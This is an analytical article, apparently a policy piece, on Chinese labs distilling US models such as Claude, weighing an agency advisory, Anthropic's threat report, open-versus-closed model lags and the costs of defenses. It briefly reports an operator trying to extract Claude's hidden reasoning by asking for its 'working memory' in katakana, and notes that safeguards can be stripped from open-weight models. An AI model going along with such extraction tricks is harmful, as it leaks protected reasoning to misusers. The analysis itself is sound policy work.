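New defenses also can't take back the answers distillers have already collected, which can be used to train several student models. Those answers lose value as better teacher models come out, so a new defense may not have its full effect until a distiller trains its next generation of models.

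Blocking six distillers out of seven achieves little if the seventh publishes its model's weights. Anyone can then download the model, run it as a teacher on their own chips, and read its full reasoning traces and token probabilities. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judge that two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, can do many of the coding and agentic tasks that Anthropic built its business on. If Moonshot taught Kimi K3 something it had learned from Claude, other laboratories can now learn it from Kimi K3 without sending Anthropic any requests.

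### Is distillation the "critical core"?

How much these defenses slow the accused companies depends on how heavily those companies rely on distillation. NSA, CISA and FBI call it "the critical core" of the companies' model development, which they infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. But scale shows how much the companies wanted the data and doesn't show how much the data improved their models. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that neither the agencies nor Anthropic quantified the role of distillation in China's AI sector.

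The strongest evidence of scale is the threat report Anthropic published two days after the advisory. Anthropic counted nearly 200 million exchanges in five campaigns, according to *Anthropic детально описує кампанії кібершпигунства від Alibaba, Moonshot AI та DeepSeek* (Сизов, 2026), an article on a Ukrainian technology site. One operator tried to get at Claude's hidden reasoning by asking it to translate its "working memory" into Japanese written only in katakana.

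Alibaba's campaign accounted for 151 million of the exchanges. It peaked at nearly 3 million a day through more than 3,500 accounts, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*. That is up to about 860 exchanges a day per account, over five times the 160 a programmer might manage in a working day. Most of the copying was from models less capable than Anthropic's best. Anthropic says only one of the misuse cases in the report, a distillation case, involved its Fable or Mythos models.

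Anthropic makes a more cautious claim than the agencies. In February it wrote that Chinese laboratories' rapid advances depend ["in significant part"](#) on capabilities taken from American models.

Anthropic supports export controls on chips, so it has an interest in that conclusion. If Chinese companies advance by copying, their progress doesn't show that the controls have failed.

China's government rejects the accusations. Uren reported that its embassy in Washington called the White House's April memorandum "pure slander." The six companies did not answer reporters' questions about the advisory. But when *Nature* published DeepSeek's paper on R1 in September 2025, the company's researchers told the journal's referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. They accepted that V3, the model from which they built R1, would have absorbed some AI-written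 text from the web. CyberScoop notes that artists, authors and media organizations are suing US AI companies for training on their work without permission. Those lawsuits may weaken the companies' moral case, but they don't affect how much distillation helps.

In a detailed independent analysis in February, Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, estimated that Moonshot and MiniMax took 150 to 400 billion tokens of data from Claude, enough to improve the later stages of a model's training. He expected DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges to have a negligible effect, and he would not call distillation a crucial factor in these companies' abilities. Researchers have often seen a teacher model's outputs make a student model worse, so working out how to use them is a research problem. Distillation also doesn't remove the largest use of computing in reinforcement learning, which is generating the student's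 own text.

The volumes have grown since then. At Lambert's 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, 200 million exchanges come to 2 to 5 trillion tokens, about 12 times his February estimate. The benefit has probably grown much less. Many of those tokens are repeats, because agents resend the earlier conversation with every request, and later examples of a skill usually improve the student model less than the first ones.

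Toner told the Senate in April that public information did not show how significant distillation was. She thought it unlikely to be the main reason that Chinese companies keep up, and considered several other factors, including real innovation, at least as important. The public evidence fits her view better than the agencies'. It shows that the companies put great effort into distillation, but not that their models would be far behind without it.

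Defenses can delay a company by no more than the time that distillation saves it. If copying shortens a nine-month project by one month, a perfect defense delays the model by one month.

### Checking the advisory's lists

The agencies list the models that each company distilled. They say DeepSeek used twelve models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But DeepSeek first released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, according to a timeline in *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026). Eight of the twelve models came out after that.

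DeepSeek updated both models during 2025, which explains part of the discrepancy. The table shows how many of the listed models were available before each release. It leaves out "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano" because OpenAI never used those exact names.

| DeepSeek release | Listed models already available | Newest of them |
|---|---|---|
| V3, December 2024 | 2 of 10 | GPT-4o |
| R1, January 2025 | 2 of 10 | GPT-4o |
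| V3 update, March 2025 | 3 of 10 | Claude 3.7 |
| R1 update, May 2025 | 6 of 10 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
| V3.1, August 2025 | 9 of 10 | GPT-5 |
| V3.2, December 2025 | 10 of 10 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |

Only V3.2 could have learned from all ten models, and DeepSeek released it about six months after the period the agencies give. Neither version of R1 could have learned from Grok 4, Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5.

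Of the models on the agencies' list, the original R1, which made DeepSeek famous for reasoning, could have learned only from GPT-4, GPT-4o and perhaps a smaller relative. Neither GPT-4 nor GPT-4o writes a separate reasoning trace. According to Interconnects, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of stealing reasoning traces when R1 came out, but the list does not include o1, the reasoning model OpenAI was selling at the time.

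The agencies also call DeepSeek's quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the true cost of the distilled data. DeepSeek's technical report did say that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments. The price of the data may also have been small. At 25,000 tokens per exchange and $10 per million tokens, the 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek would cost

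150,000 × 25,000 × $10 ÷ 1,000,000 = $37,500

or less than 1 percent of $5.6 million. DeepSeek may have taken far more from other providers, and producing data of the same quality independently would have cost much more.

Moonshot's list has 18 entries but fewer than 18 models, because "Nano Banana" is the popular name for Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, which is also listed. The list includes GPT-3, but OpenAI withdrew the original GPT-3 models from its API in January 2024, before the alleged campaign began in mid-2025. Moonshot could have downloaded another entry, GPT-oss-20b, so its presence is not evidence of fraudulent access. MiniMax's list includes Gemini 3 Pro as a teacher for M2, but Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, a month after M2's first release, so it could only have contributed to a later version.

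Anthropic has its own evidence that some of these companies ran campaigns against Claude, so these errors don't clear them. But because of the errors, the lists don't reliably show which teacher helped which student, and without that information nobody can work out how much a student would have lost if a particular teacher had been better protected.

### The gap between open and closed models

Another approach is to look at how far the accused companies' models trail closed ones. These companies publish the weights of many of their models, so the lag between open-weight and closed models gives a rough estimate. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measures this lag from the first day a publicly available closed model matched or beat the open-weight model's score to the day the open-weight model's weights became public.

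| Model | Developer | Weights public | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta (US) | July 2024 | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek (China) | January 2025 | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot (China) | July 2026 | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot (China) | November 2026 | 64 days |
| Ergo | Amazon (US) | December 2026 | 175 days |

On December 3, Claude Fable 5.2 led the closed models with 368 points. Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with 337, a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier.

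Other measures give longer lags. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) estimated a lag of about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for Epoch AI, estimated a lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity, where the best open-weight model in October was GLM-5.3 from Z.AI (also known as Zhipu). The UK AI Security Institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) put the cybersecurity gap at four to seven months in July, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

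Moonshot's lag fell from 95 to 64 days between July and November, while Anthropic was strengthening its defenses. Fable 5.1, the model Moonshot caught up with, was among those that Anthropic protected with preserved thinking. The shorter lag doesn't prove that the defenses failed, because Moonshot may have collected much of its data before the new protections, and Kimi K3.1 Pro might have been even better without them.

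The lag also depends on when companies release their models. If Anthropic had released Fable 5.1 two weeks later, the lag at Kimi K3.1 Pro's release would have been 50 days instead of 64, with no change in either model. Raschka cautions that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. The choice of test matters too. Cloutier and colleagues argue that every benchmark reflects the period in which it was made, and Lambert believes that Chinese laboratories approach benchmarks in a way that makes their models look closer to the frontier than they are.

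Access to chips may affect the lag more than distillation does. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that about 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. Uren reports that DeepSeek's V4 came out late because the company first tried and failed to train it on Huawei chips. But chips don't fully explain the lag, since Amazon has plenty of them and its Ergo was further behind at release than either Kimi model.

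The gap helps test the agencies' claim that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on significant amounts of data from Claude Fable 5. By Raschka's dates, Fable 5 had come out by June 9, which left Moonshot at most about seven weeks before it published Kimi K3's weights in July. That is short but possible for the last stages of training. But Kimi K3 only matched the score of a closed model from March or April, so any data Moonshot took from Fable 5 did not bring Kimi K3 up to Fable 5's level.

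Comparing skills would be a better test of the defenses. If protecting Claude's reasoning slows distillers, their models should fall further behind in skills that Claude teaches especially well than in mathematics, which they can learn from many models. Researchers would need to measure the lag in each skill before and after the protections took effect, and the later measurement would need to use student models trained on data collected after that point.

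### What refusing distillers costs

The "meaningful revenue" that Anthropic says it gave up by turning distillers away is probably small compared with its total sales. If it refused 5 trillion tokens at $10 per million, it lost $50 million. Cloutier and colleagues put its annualized revenue at more than $65 billion, so it earns $50 million about every seven hours. At the same price per token, Anthropic would have to refuse 65 trillion tokens to lose 1 percent of a year's revenue. It loses nothing by refusing customers who pay with stolen cards.

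A distiller that can't buy tokens from Anthropic may spend the same budget with a competitor, which rewards whichever provider checks its customers least. A smaller provider may also find it harder than Anthropic does to turn down a large customer.

Refusing distillers can still make commercial sense. According to Mozilla, the best open-weight model in September scored three points below the best closed model on a general index and cost 60 percent as much. If Anthropic's defenses kept a cheap rival from taking just 1 percent of its sales for one month, Anthropic would save about $54 million, slightly more than the $50 million in this example.

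### What a delay is worth

Uren doubts that the US government's measures will stop distillation, because AI is so important that Chinese labs will be fully committed to getting around them. Lambert writes in Interconnects that blocking distillation completely is almost impossible while the best models are available through APIs. A developer could offer its models only inside its own products, but he doubts that any leading lab will risk giving up its API soon. Both Uren and Lambert think restricting chips would do more.

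Toner warns that focusing too narrowly on distillation could distract from other ways of taking the same knowledge. In spring 2026, hackers stole four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading US AI companies. Much of that data could probably help train advanced models, and limits on API accounts would not have protected it.

Defenses can still be useful without stopping distillation. Lambert describes distillation as a shortcut to more computing power, since a company that is short of chips can buy text from a teacher model instead of generating it. His team used millions of GPU hours to produce synthetic data for Olmo 3. One million GPU hours is equivalent to 1,000 AI chips running for about six weeks. If defenses force a Chinese laboratory to generate more of its own data, it has fewer chips left for reinforcement learning and research. Defenses and export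 controls therefore reinforce each other.

Even a short delay can matter in cybersecurity. Anthropic says that Zhipu distilled the cyber capabilities of leading US models. Bogaart and colleagues report that in a test by Epoch AI, Zhipu's GLM-5.3 used security patches that had not yet reached users to produce working attacks on six versions of Firefox, for about $1,000 each. Once such a model's weights are public, its developer can't recall it, and others can remove its safeguards. AISI therefore treats the gap between closed and open-weight models as advance notice. If defenses added two weeks to a 93-day gap, software companies would have about 15 percent more time to use the best closed models to find flaws and to get the patches to users.
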